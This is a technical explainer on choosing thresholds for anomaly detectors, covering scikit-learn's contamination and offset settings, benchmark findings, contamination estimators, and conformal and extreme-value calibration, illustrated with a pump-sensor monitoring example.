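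Before release 0.22, `IsolationForest` and `LocalOutlierFactor` also used a default `contamination` of 0.1. Code that doesn't set this parameter therefore flags 10% of the training data in those older releases and applies a fixed cut-off in newer ones.

### What −0.5 and −1.5 flag

An isolation forest gives a point a score of −0.5 when the point's average path length equals the reference value c(n). With the default subsample of 256 rows, c(256) is 10.24, so `'auto'` flags every point that takes fewer than 10.24 splits on average to isolate. With a training set of 100 rows, the reference value falls to 8.36.

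The −0.5 threshold is based on the role of 0.5 in the original paper, according to a comment in scikit-learn's *sklearn/ensemble/_iforest.py*. According to the description of `offset_`, inliers score close to 0 and outliers close to −1, but inliers cannot get close to 0 with the default settings. A path has at most eight splits, and adding the correction c(m) for the readings left in the group brings its length to at most about 18, so no score exceeds about −0.29. Ordinary readings mostly score between −0.4 and −0.5, close to the threshold.

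This is because the reference path length is the average when a split is equally likely to leave any number of points on the left, a condition that evenly spread readings on one sensor meet. For such data, the default threshold is the average path length of the training readings in a tree, and many ordinary readings have shorter paths than that.

The one-feature formula for fully grown trees estimates how many normal readings the detector would flag. If normal readings spread evenly over a range, only new readings in the middle third need more than 10.24 splits, so the detector would flag the other two thirds. Scikit-learn's limit of eight splits adds up to about half a split to the path of a new reading, which could lower the share to one third. For Gaussian readings, the same calculation gives 16% to 22%. The default can therefore produce hundreds of false alarms a day on a sensor that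 reports every minute.

By default, `LocalOutlierFactor` uses a threshold of −1.5, so it flags a point when its neighbours have on average more than 1.5 times its local reachability density. That density is the inverse of a distance, so its relation to the ordinary density of the data depends on the number of features. If the data fill all d dimensions, a factor of 1.5 in distance corresponds to a factor of 1.5ᵈ in density, which is 2.25 for two features and about 58 for ten. With more features, a point must therefore lie in a much emptier region before the default flags it.

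### A number for contamination

If the user passes a number for `contamination`, `IsolationForest` scores the whole training set and places the threshold at the matching percentile. `EllipticEnvelope` does the same with negative squared distances in Debian's copy of *elliptic_envelope.py*, which comes from an old release of scikit-learn. Setting `contamination=0.1` therefore rejects 10% of the training points, whether or not any of them are anomalies. For the month of readings from a healthy pump, that is 4,300 readings, or 143 a day. `EllipticEnvelope` uses `contamination=0.1` by default, and `OneClassSVM` with its default `nu` places about half of a large clean training set outside the boundary.

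A smaller number does not solve the problem entirely. The percentile function interpolates between neighbouring scores, so any value above 0 puts the threshold above the lowest training score and flags at least one row, unless the lowest scores are tied. In the four-reading example for the isolation forest, the training scores are −0.684, −0.454, −0.341 and −0.326. The results for three settings are:

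| `contamination` | `offset_` | Training readings flagged | New reading 90, score −0.637 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'auto'` | −0.5 | 100 | Flagged |
| 0.25 | −0.51 | 100 | Flagged |
| 0.01 | −0.68 | 100 | Accepted |

With `contamination=0.01`, the threshold is so close to the score of the outlier at 100 that a new reading of 90 passes.

The `contamination` value has no effect on the trees, the ellipse or the neighbours, so it does not change the ranking of the points or the AUROC. Users can change the threshold without retraining by assigning a new value to `offset_` on the fitted detector. With a one-class SVM, changing `nu` usually changes the weights and therefore the ranking.

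### Why the false alarm rate on new data differs

A threshold set at a percentile of the training scores gives the intended false alarm rate only if new normal points score like the training points. But a detector is fitted to its training points, so they tend to look more normal than new ones. The difference depends on the detector and the size of the training set.

The effect is easiest to calculate for an ellipse. For clean Gaussian data and the ordinary covariance matrix, the squared distances of the training points follow a scaled beta distribution and those of new points a scaled F distribution. With `contamination=0.1`, these give:

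| Rows | Features | Training points flagged | New normal points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 500 | 100 | 10% | 66% |

In the last case, two thirds of the new normal points lie outside the threshold, and the robust estimate in `EllipticEnvelope` should do somewhat worse.

An isolation forest trained on the 43,000 pump readings has almost no such problem. With 256 training rows or fewer, a training reading's path is about half a split longer than a new reading's. For evenly spread readings from one sensor and fully grown trees, this would raise the false alarm rate from 10% to about 17%, ignoring random differences in the gaps between readings.

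`LocalOutlierFactor` takes the percentile from `negative_outlier_factor_`, which is computed without counting any training point as its own neighbour. When the training set is much larger than k, the threshold is therefore close to the one new points would give. A small difference remains because a training point, unlike a new point, can be a neighbour of its own neighbours.

One-class SVMs can be far off, as the test on handwritten zeros showed, and a large `gamma` makes the error worse. Held-out normal data avoid this bias for every detector, and the next section explains how to use them.

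### How anomalies in the training data affect the threshold

The two-year archive of pump readings contains about 1,050,000 rows. Suppose that 2% of them, or 21,000, come from a fault, and that a detector ranks every faulty reading as more abnormal than every normal one. Setting `contamination=0.02` then labels every reading correctly. With 0.1, the detector flags 105,000 readings, and four out of five are normal. With 0.01, it flags only half of the faulty readings.

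In general, if the true share is γ and the user sets c, a perfect ranking gives

false alarm rate = (c − γ)/(1 − γ) if c is larger than γ

detection rate = c/γ if c is smaller than γ

When anomalies are rare, a small error in c can make a large share of the alarms false, because the number of false alarms depends on c − γ and the number of true ones on γ. If γ is 0.02, for example, setting c to 0.04 makes half of the alarms false.

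The anomalies in the training data usually also make the ranking worse, and changing `contamination` afterwards cannot repair that.

### How much the ranking suffers

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 14 unsupervised, 7 semi-supervised and 9 supervised detectors on 57 tabular datasets. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, kept the default settings, and averaged over three runs. In one experiment, they duplicated the anomalies in both the training and test data so that each appeared up to six times. In a dataset with 5% anomalies, including each one six times raises their share to 24%.

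Han and colleagues found that almost all the unsupervised detectors performed worse when anomalies were duplicated, roughly in proportion to the number of copies. With six copies of each anomaly, the AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16.43%, while the semi-supervised detectors lost 0.05% and the supervised ones gained 0.13%. They attribute the drop to the unsupervised detectors' assumption that anomalies are a small minority, which labels make unnecessary.

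Copying every test anomaly the same number of times does not change the AUROC, because each anomaly still ranks as more anomalous than the same share of normal points. The drop in AUROC therefore comes from the copies in the training data. Exact copies are a harsh test for detectors based on neighbours, since each copy has several others at distance zero. Real faults that repeat with small variations should harm these detectors less, unless more than k of them lie close together.

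Wei and Armanfard (2026), in *ICLAD*, compared many detectors on the same 57 datasets, in which the share of anomalies ranges from 0.03% to almost 40%. In the one-class setting, they trained on half of the normal points and tested on the other half and all the anomalies. In the unsupervised setting, they drew the training set at random, with replacement, from the full dataset, which was also the test set.

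The best detectors were not the same in the two settings. DTE-NP, a variant of the nearest-neighbour distance, was in the top group after clean training, but it lost much of its accuracy after contaminated training. So did LUNAR, a neural network that scores points from their nearest neighbours. Three older methods were among the strongest under contamination:

- the minimum covariance determinant, which fits an ellipse to the most concentrated half of the data
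- the isolation forest, whose small subsamples contain few anomalies
- CBLOF, which groups the data into clusters and scores a point by its distance from a large one.

All three limit the influence of a small group of anomalies, either by ignoring it or by thinning it out, which probably explains their robustness. The nearest-neighbour detectors weight every training point equally, so a few faulty readings in the training set are enough to make similar faults look normal.

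ICLAD itself is a neural network that Wei and Armanfard trained on millions of synthetic detection tasks. It takes a new training set as input and scores new points without any further training. They also trained versions that saw only some kinds of task, and the average AUROC shows the cost of a wrong assumption about the training data:

| Tasks that the network learned from | AUROC, clean training data | AUROC, contaminated training data |
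|---|---|---|
| Clean training sets only | 84.00 | 68.26 |
| Contaminated training sets only | 82.61 | 74.80 |
| Both, and some with labelled anomalies | 83.97 | 75.17 |

The network trained to assume clean data lost almost 16 points under contamination. The full version, which learned from contaminated sets, lost only 9, so the assumption accounted for about 7 points of the loss. Learning from contaminated sets lowered performance on clean data by just 1.4 points. When it is unclear whether a training set is clean, assuming that it is contaminated therefore loses less. Under contamination, ICLAD kept its advantage only on AUROC. Strong classical detectors did better on F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, and CBLOF was best overall.

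Besides contamination, the two settings differed in whether the training and test sets overlapped. Drawing with replacement puts about 63% of all the points into the training set, some of them more than once, and the test set includes these points too. A detector based on neighbours may therefore find a copy of a test point in the training set, at distance zero, which makes anomalies harder to spot. This overlap may explain some of the drop in performance of DTE-NP and LUNAR.

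### Why the scores alone do not fix the share

Without labels, the scores alone can't determine the share of anomalies. Any set of scores is compatible with a contamination of zero, because the normal data may have a long tail. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Multiple Thresholding*, call choosing an optimal threshold an ill-posed problem when the scores of normal points and anomalies overlap.

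Transforming the scores can change how many points a threshold rule flags, even without changing the ranking of the points. The interquartile rule, for example, flags a score above Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores and higher scores are more abnormal. For clean Gaussian data with two features, scored by squared Mahalanobis distance, the quartiles are 0.58 and 2.77, so the threshold is 6.07 and the rule flags 4.8% of the points. If the score is the distance instead of its square, the quartiles are 0.76 and 1.67, so the threshold is 3.03 and the rule flags 1.0%.

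The ranking is the same in both cases, and the true share of anomalies is zero. The estimate depends on the shape of the score distribution, which a change of scale can alter without changing the ranking. Every method that estimates contamination from scores must therefore assume something about how the scores of normal points are distributed.

### PyThresh

PyThresh is a Python library with more than 30 such methods, which it calls thresholders, including the interquartile rule, z-scores, clustering, change-point detection and mixture models. Each takes a list of scores and labels every point 1 for an anomaly or 0 for a normal point. The library works alongside PyOD and treats higher scores as more abnormal, so users of scikit-learn have to reverse the sign of `score_samples` first.

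The project tested its thresholders on 16 datasets, using scores from six detectors, including the isolation forest, the minimum covariance determinant and nearest neighbours. It evaluated the resulting labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones, and compared each result with the one obtained by setting the threshold from the true contamination. This separates the error in the threshold from the error in the ranking.

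In PyThresh's *Benchmarks*, a mixture-model thresholder called MIXMOD came closest on average to the results obtained with the true contamination. CLF, a linear classifier, varied least between datasets. Many thresholders did better than a contamination picked at random between 1% and 20%, but nearly all tended to overestimate the contamination, so they produce more false alarms than the true value would. The developers recommend checking the predicted contamination after every use. They ran these tests themselves with default settings, and the best method changed when they repeated the comparison on ten smaller datasets.

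Running time can matter with large tables. Going by the growth rates the project lists, many thresholders would take about 18 seconds for the pump's 43,000 scores, MIXMOD about 43 seconds, and GAMGMM, the slowest on the list, about half an hour. The interquartile rule takes less than a millisecond.

### Estimating the share with ten detectors

GAMGMM implements a method by Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. Instead of a single threshold, it produces a probability distribution for the contamination γ:

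1. Score every point with ten different detectors, including the isolation forest, LOF and the one-class SVM. Take logarithms to shorten the long tails, then standardise each detector's scores. Each point is now a list of ten numbers.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters to these lists. The method chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Order the clusters from most to least abnormal. A cluster ranks high if its average scores are high and vary little.
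4. Estimate the probability that the most abnormal cluster consists of anomalies, then that the next one does too, and so on. A cluster can be anomalous only if all the more abnormal ones are.
5. Add up the sizes of the anomalous clusters, weighted by these probabilities.

The method assumes that each cluster contains only anomalies or only normal points. It also caps the contamination at 25%. The user sets the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that they contain more than 15% anomalies. Both are 1% by default.

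In tests by Perini and colleagues, changing either answer to values between 0.01% and 10% had no large effect on the estimated distributions. But the method chooses its remaining parameters so that the final distribution matches the two stated probabilities. With the defaults, it will therefore give a 99% probability that a perfectly clean month of pump data contains anomalies, and a 99% probability that a badly contaminated archive contains less than 15% anomalies. It can refine a reasonable guess, but it cannot determine whether the training data are clean.

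Perini and colleagues tested the method on 22 datasets, two of them with sensor data from wind turbines that sometimes ice up. They compared it with 21 thresholders from PyThresh, averaging each one's estimate over the ten detectors. Their method had a mean absolute error of 0.026, against 0.033 for the next best and 0.036 for the third. It came first on 8 datasets. The distributions were also well calibrated, with stated probabilities within 5 percentage points of the observed frequencies in more than 76% of cases and never off by more than 10 points.

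An average error of 2.6 percentage points is small when 10% of the data are anomalies. But in the pump archive, where the true share is 2%, an estimate 2.6 points too high would make more than half of the alarms false, even with a perfect ranking.

They then used the estimates to set thresholds and measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged points that are anomalies. Compared with using the true contamination, F1 was about 12% lower with their method, 13% lower with the next best and 28% lower with the third. The thresholder with the second-smallest error in estimating contamination was not among these three, so a good average estimate does not guarantee good labels. In a quarter of cases the estimate gave a better F1 than the true contamination, because the detectors' rankings contained errors. The comparison covers only the detector that ranked best on each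 dataset, and a user without labels would not know which one that is.

### A threshold from changes in rank

Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map normal data close to a fixed centre and scores a point by its distance from that centre. Its ranking of the points shifts from one pass through the training data to the next. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) use these shifts to find the threshold in *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics*.

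They assume that normal points swap ranks mostly with other normal points and anomalies mostly with other anomalies. Few points should then cross the boundary between the two groups. For every possible rank δ, they count the points that moved from one side of δ to the other between two passes and divide by the product of the numbers of points on the two sides:

crossings / (δ × (n − δ))

Without the division, the smallest count would always occur near the ends of the ranking, where few points can cross. The threshold is the rank with the lowest ratio, averaged over all passes so far. The network then trains only on the points that stayed on the normal side in both passes.

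They tried this on ten datasets with between 1.2% and 34.9% anomalies. The averages over the ten datasets are:

| Training data for Deep SVDD | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 76.7 | – |
| Points below the threshold from rank changes | 80.0 | 31.0 |
| The most normal points, given the true share of anomalies | 80.8 | 37.7 |

Removing suspected anomalies during training achieved most of the AUROC gain that would have come from knowing the true share of anomalies. Labelling worked less well, and on a diabetes dataset where 34.9% of the points are anomalies, F1 was 18.2 with the estimated threshold and 45.4 with the true share. The estimate suits ranking better than labelling because a few wrongly labelled points do little harm to training but count directly as errors in F1.

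They also tested Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups with the smallest possible variance within each. Its average F1 was only 11.6. A few anomalies with extreme scores probably pushed the threshold so high that the method flagged only those. The rank-based threshold avoids this because an extreme score has the same effect on a ranking as a moderately high one.

The method needs a detector that trains in repeated passes. `IsolationForest`, `LocalOutlierFactor` and `EllipticEnvelope` fit once and produce no sequence of rankings to compare, so users have to estimate the contamination from the final scores or from what they know about how the data were produced.

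## How can a threshold be set when only normal data have been seen?

With clean normal data there is no contamination to estimate. Instead, the engineers can choose the false alarm rate they will tolerate and find the matching threshold from the scores of a calibration set, which is normal data kept out of training. New normal readings should score like the calibration set because neither was used in training. Scikit-learn applies `contamination` to the training scores, which new normal readings can't be expected to match.

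### The procedure

1. Split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set of n points.
2. Fit the detector, and any preprocessing such as standardisation, on the training set only.
3. Score the calibration set with `score_samples`.
4. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate α.
5. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to a whole number k. The k-th lowest calibration score is the cut-off, and every new point that scores below it is an alarm.

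With n = 99 and α = 5%, k is 5, so the detector flags a reading that scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. With the same 99 points and α below 1%, k is 0 and the detector can never raise an alarm. A sensor that reports every minute produces 1,440 readings a day, so allowing one false alarm a day means setting α = 1/1,440, which requires at least 1,439 calibration readings.

The safest way to apply the cut-off is to compare the output of `score_samples` with it. Assigning the cut-off to `offset_` has the same effect for most of the detectors, but not for `OneClassSVM`, whose `predict` method uses LIBSVM's internal boundary instead.

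Holding back data to set the threshold barely affects an isolation forest, because each tree uses only 256 rows by default. It has a larger effect on an ellipsoid fitted in 100 dimensions, which needs as many rows as possible.

Pump readings taken a minute apart resemble each other, so if the engineers split the month at random, most calibration readings will have a near-copy in the training set. A nearest-neighbour detector will then score them as more normal than next month's readings, and the cut-off will be too high. It is safer to train on the first 23 days and calibrate on the last seven, which contain about 10,000 readings.

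### Why the false alarm rate stays below the target

The conformal p-value turns the same comparison into a number for each new point x with score s(x):

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

A reading that scores below all 99 calibration readings has a p-value of 0.01, and one whose score falls in the middle has a p-value of about 0.5. Flagging x when p(x) ≤ α flags the same readings as the cut-off above.

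The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration points and the new normal point is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof takes three steps:

- Put the new score together with the n calibration scores. Call a score "low" if at most k of these n + 1 scores, itself included, are at or below it. The rule flags the new point exactly when its score is low.
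- At most k scores can be low, because the highest low score has all the other low scores at or below it.
- The scoring rule does not depend on any of these n + 1 points, so each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the new score is low is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

If no two scores are equal, exactly k of them are low, so the false alarm rate is exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only reduce the rate.

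The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the detector, but it does require a scoring rule that stays fixed after training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that COPOD, ECOD and a few other PyOD detectors do not meet this condition, so their conformal p-values are not valid.

A few unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set can lower the threshold, so that the rule raises fewer alarms. Suppose that three of the 99 calibration readings come from a fault and have the lowest scores. The fifth-lowest score is then only the second lowest of the 96 normal ones. The false alarm rate falls to 2/97, or about 2%, and the detection rate falls too.

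### What a single calibration set delivers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, but they will draw only one. To see how much the rate varies, replace each calibration score by the share of normal points that score lower. If there are no ties, these shares are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the false alarm rate is the k-th lowest of them. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain, it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For a 5% target:

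| Calibration points | Cut-off | Distribution of the real rate | Standard deviation | One set in ten gives more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th lowest | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 7.9% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 500th lowest | Beta(500, 9,500) | 0.2 points | 5.3% |

The relative spread is about 1/√k, so lower targets need more calibration data. A 0.1% target needs k = 50 to have the same relative spread as the 5% target in the middle row, and that takes 49,999 calibration points.

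Engineers who want to control more than the average false-alarm rate can use the same distribution to choose a stricter cut-off. With 99 calibration points, flagging only scores below the second-lowest keeps the false-alarm rate under 5% for 96% of calibration sets, but lowers the average rate to 2%. With 999 points, using the 41st-lowest score keeps the rate under 5% with more than 90% confidence, and the average rate is 4.1%, much closer to 5%.

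This works for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also constructed adjusted p-values that hold for all targets at once, with a probability the user sets. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

### Judging many points at once

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a healthy pump that reports every minute produces about 14 false alarms a day. The engineers may care more about what share of alarms are worth investigating. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among flagged points, where the share counts as zero if no points are flagged.

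The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share for a batch of m points. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k points with the smallest p-values. Suppose the 20 smallest of 1,000 p-values are all at most 0.002. If every point were normal, about 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 would have p-values that low. Two out of 20 is 10%, so the procedure flags all 20 at α = 10%.

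The usual proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. If that set happens to contain no very low scores, the p-values of all new points are too small, so they look more abnormal than they should. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two normal points' p-values is 1/(n + 2).

Small correlations between the p-values can invalidate a test that combines evidence from many points. Fisher's combination test sums the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomaly. With 1,000 calibration points and 3,000 test points, the correlations quadruple the variance of this sum. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% then raises a false alarm for about 20% of clean batches.

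The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because the p-values are positively dependent. When a normal point's p-value is low enough to cause a false alarm, the other p-values tend to be low too, so the procedure flags more points and each false alarm makes up a smaller share of them. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have the required kind of positive dependence. The FDR therefore stays at or below α, again on average over calibration sets.

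### How many calibration points a rare anomaly needs

With n calibration points, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For a lone anomaly among 1,000 points at an FDR of 10%, the procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001. The calibration set therefore needs at least 9,999 points, however extreme the anomaly is. With fewer calibration points, the procedure can flag the anomaly only if some normal points also have very low p-values.

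Several anomalies in the same batch help one another. If m₁ anomalies all score below the whole calibration set, they can carry the decision alone when

n + 1 ≥ m / (α × m₁)

For ten anomalies among 1,000 points, 999 calibration points are enough. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculated in *Beyond Validity* that, with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, a perfect detector finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but no detector can find more than 3.1% of them on average if there are five.

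The decision about a point also depends on the rest of its batch. In a simulation with 2,500 calibration points and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, Hennhöfer and Preisach followed one anomaly whose score never changed. The procedure flagged it 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% in a batch of 250. Engineers should therefore define the batch, such as one day of readings, before looking at the p-values.

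### Results on real data

Bates and colleagues trained isolation forests on normal points from seven datasets, calibrated them on up to 2,000 other normal points and tested them on sets with 10% anomalies. They aimed for an FDR of 20% and repeated the experiment with different random splits. They also used Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal points and relaxes the procedure accordingly. The last two columns show the average share of anomalies detected.

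| Dataset | Average FDR | FDR exceeded by one run in ten | Found, ordinary p-values | Found, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

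The average FDR was below the target on every dataset except the digits, where it was 20.2%, but in some runs the FDR was well above 20%. The adjusted p-values brought the figures in the third column down to about 20% or less. The adjustment removed almost no detections on Shuttle but three quarters of them on the digits. On ALOI the detector met its target because it made no detections.

Testing small groups of readings can recover some of the losses. Bates and colleagues also used Fisher's test to combine p-values in groups of ten. Half of the points in each anomalous group were anomalies. With a stricter FDR target of 10%, they detected 60% of the anomalous groups in Mammography and 97% in the digits. Groups this small avoid most of the damage from the shared calibration set. The approach suits a fault that lasts for many readings, but Fisher's test assumes that the readings are independent,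 and consecutive pump readings are not.

Hennhöfer and Preisach asked whether poor results come from the detector or from too few calibration points. They used batches of 100 points with five anomalies and an FDR target of 10%, and chose the detector with the best AUROC for each dataset. One of them, iNNE, is a relative of the isolation forest that isolates points with nearest-neighbour balls. Four of their eight datasets show the pattern:

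| Dataset and detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.5% false alarms | Anomalies found, n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, iNNE | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Pendigits, isolation forest | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Satellite, HBOS | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 33.5% |
| Campaign, HBOS | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

With 100 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which is above the 0.005 needed to flag five anomalies, so no detector could find more than 2.6% of the anomalies on average. With 2,000 points, p-values can be small enough, and the remaining differences in results come from the detectors.

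AUROC predicts those differences poorly. The detector for Pendigits has a much higher AUROC than the one for Satellite but finds an eighth as many anomalies, because few of the Pendigits anomalies score below nearly all the normal points. Across 24 pairs of dataset and detector, the share of anomalies found had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the detection rate at 0.5% false alarms.

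### Reusing scarce normal data

With only 100 normal readings, an even split leaves 50 for training and 50 for calibration, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/51. Cross-conformal methods use every reading for both purposes. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a detector on nine and score the tenth. After ten rounds, every reading has a score from a detector that did not train on it, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

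The extreme case, leave-one-out, trains one detector per reading. Bootstrap versions draw many random samples with replacement, train a detector on each, and score every reading with the detectors whose samples did not include it.

These methods need more computation. They also lose the exact guarantee, because the proof above needs one scoring rule for all n + 1 points and here different detectors score different calibration points. The "plus" versions keep all the detectors and combine their scores for each new point. The versions that need less computation train one final detector on all the data, so they also rely on its scores being close to the other detectors' scores.

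Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach's Python package, nonconform, includes all of these. It wraps detectors from scikit-learn or PyOD, and its `select` method computes the p-values and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In their example, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration points found 99% of the anomalies in the Shuttle data, with 18% false discoveries against a target of 20%. The package can also calibrate a detector that is already in use, given fresh normal data. Another package, fcnd, offers full-conformal novelty detection, which needs no separate calibration set. According to the Python Package Index (PyPI), it includes wrappers for common scikit-learn detectors.

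### When normal behaviour changes

Exchangeability fails if the pump behaves differently after calibration, for example because it runs at a higher load in summer or wears slowly without being faulty. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, faced this problem when they wanted to start monitoring 112 gas turbines after only two months of data. Two months do not cover all the conditions in which a healthy turbine runs, so a new operating condition can look like a fault.

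If the mix of conditions changes but each condition still produces the same kind of readings, weights can repair the p-values. The weight w(x) is the density of readings like x in the new period divided by their density in the calibration period:

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration points scoring at or below s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration points)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 calibration readings come from full load and 300 from idling, and that next month the shares reverse. If a cut-off flags 1% of normal full-load readings and 6% of normal idle ones, it flags 7 + 18 = 25 calibration readings, so an idle reading at the cut-off has an ordinary p-value of 26/1,001 = 2.6%. Next month's false alarm rate will be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.5%. To correct the p-value, each reading is weighted by the new share of its operating condition divided by the old share, which is 0.3/0.7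 = 0.43 for full load and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for idling. The weighted p-value is (2.33 + 3 + 42)/(2.33 + 300 + 700) = 4.7%, close to the actual 4.5%.

Weights cannot help with a condition that is missing from the calibration data. The user must also estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell new readings from calibration readings. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that weighting can reduce the share of anomalies detected. With a mild shift and 2,000 calibration points, the ordinary method found a median of 9.9% of the anomalies, while the weighted method found 8.1% with exact weights and 5.2% with estimated ones. Under a stronger shift, though, the ordinary method's median FDR rose to 2.48 times its target. Weighting is therefore worthwhile when the shift is large but may not be when it is small.

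Even a slight shift in the scores can distort the p-values. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a search for unknown particles that calibrates on collisions just outside the mass range of interest. The average score of ordinary collisions rose only from 0.283 to 0.292 between the two ranges, but too many of the p-values were small. Weighting by the density ratio corrected them. For time series, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) derives a bound on false alarms for a threshold based on weighted past scores, and the bound holds without exchangeability.

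The engineers can also watch the p-values for signs of drift. A conformal martingale is a running product that starts at 1 and takes one factor per reading, for example

0.5 × p^(−0.5)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The average factor is 1 when p-values are uniform, so the product tends to grow only if small p-values are too frequent. If each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would take it to 5³ = 125. P-values from one fixed calibration set don't quite meet this condition, so the 1% limit is only approximate for them.

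An alarm of this kind shows that the stream has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the pump has a fault or a new routine. Michau and Fink tested an automatic method that adds each small batch of new data to the training set if the batch raises few enough alarms. The risk is that a slowly developing fault could enter the training set as normal data.

### Extreme-value thresholds

With conformal p-values, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration points. Extreme-value theory can set such a threshold from far fewer points by assuming a shape for the tail of the score distribution. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) use its peaks-over-threshold method in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. The method treats high scores as abnormal, so scikit-learn users have to reverse the sign of their scores.

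The method first sets a moderately high level t, such as the 98th percentile of n scores. For most distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape g, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails that end at a maximum. After fitting both to the N scores above t, the threshold for a false alarm rate q is

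z = t + (σ/g) × ((qn/N)^(−g) − 1)

If the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then t is 2.05, and the excesses above it have a mean of 0.37 and a shape parameter of about −0.10. For q = 0.001 the formula gives 3.10, and the correct value is 3.09. For q = 0.00001 it gives 4.18, and the correct value is 4.26. The lower threshold would produce about one and a half times the intended number of false alarms.

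With real data the shape g is uncertain. A sample of 1,000 scores has only 20 above t, which gives g a standard error of about 0.2. If the estimate of g is one standard error too low or too high, with the average excess unchanged, the threshold for q = 0.001 stays between 3.0 and 3.2. For q = 0.00001 it ranges from 3.5 to 5.8, and a threshold of 3.5 would give 25 times the target false alarm rate. The conformal method cannot set a threshold for a q this small from 1,000 scores, while the extreme-value method gives one that depends on the fit.

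Siffer and colleagues' algorithm, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 values and refits the tail whenever a new value lies between t and the threshold. It treats values above the threshold as anomalies and leaves them out of the fit. On simulated Gaussian data with q = 0.001, the error in the threshold shrank as more values arrived, whatever the size of the starting sample. A variant for drifting data, DSPOT, first subtracts a moving average of recent normal values.

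They also tested SPOT on network traffic, where it monitored the share of connection requests in 50-millisecond windows. With q = 0.0001, it detected 86% of the attack traffic with a false alarm rate of just under 4%. The false alarm rate is calculated per network flow, and each alarm flags all the flows in its window, so the rate is not directly comparable with q. They recommend values of q between 0.001 and 0.00001.

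The method is a poor match for isolation forests. With one feature, an isolation forest gives every reading beyond the training range the same score, so a threshold beyond the most extreme training score would never flag anything. The method suits scores that keep growing with distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

Some users multiply the threshold by a safety factor. Michau and Fink take a percentile between the 95th and the 100th of held-out healthy scores and multiply it by a factor between 1 and 2. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies the SPOT threshold by a constant. This may reduce false alarms, but the threshold then no longer corresponds to a stated false-alarm rate. Engineers who use a safety factor should measure the resulting rate on separate normal data.

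### Why normal data cannot reveal the detection rate

The engineers can use the calibration set to estimate the false alarm rate, which depends only on how normal readings score. None of these methods lets them predict how many faults they will catch, because that depends on where the faults fall.

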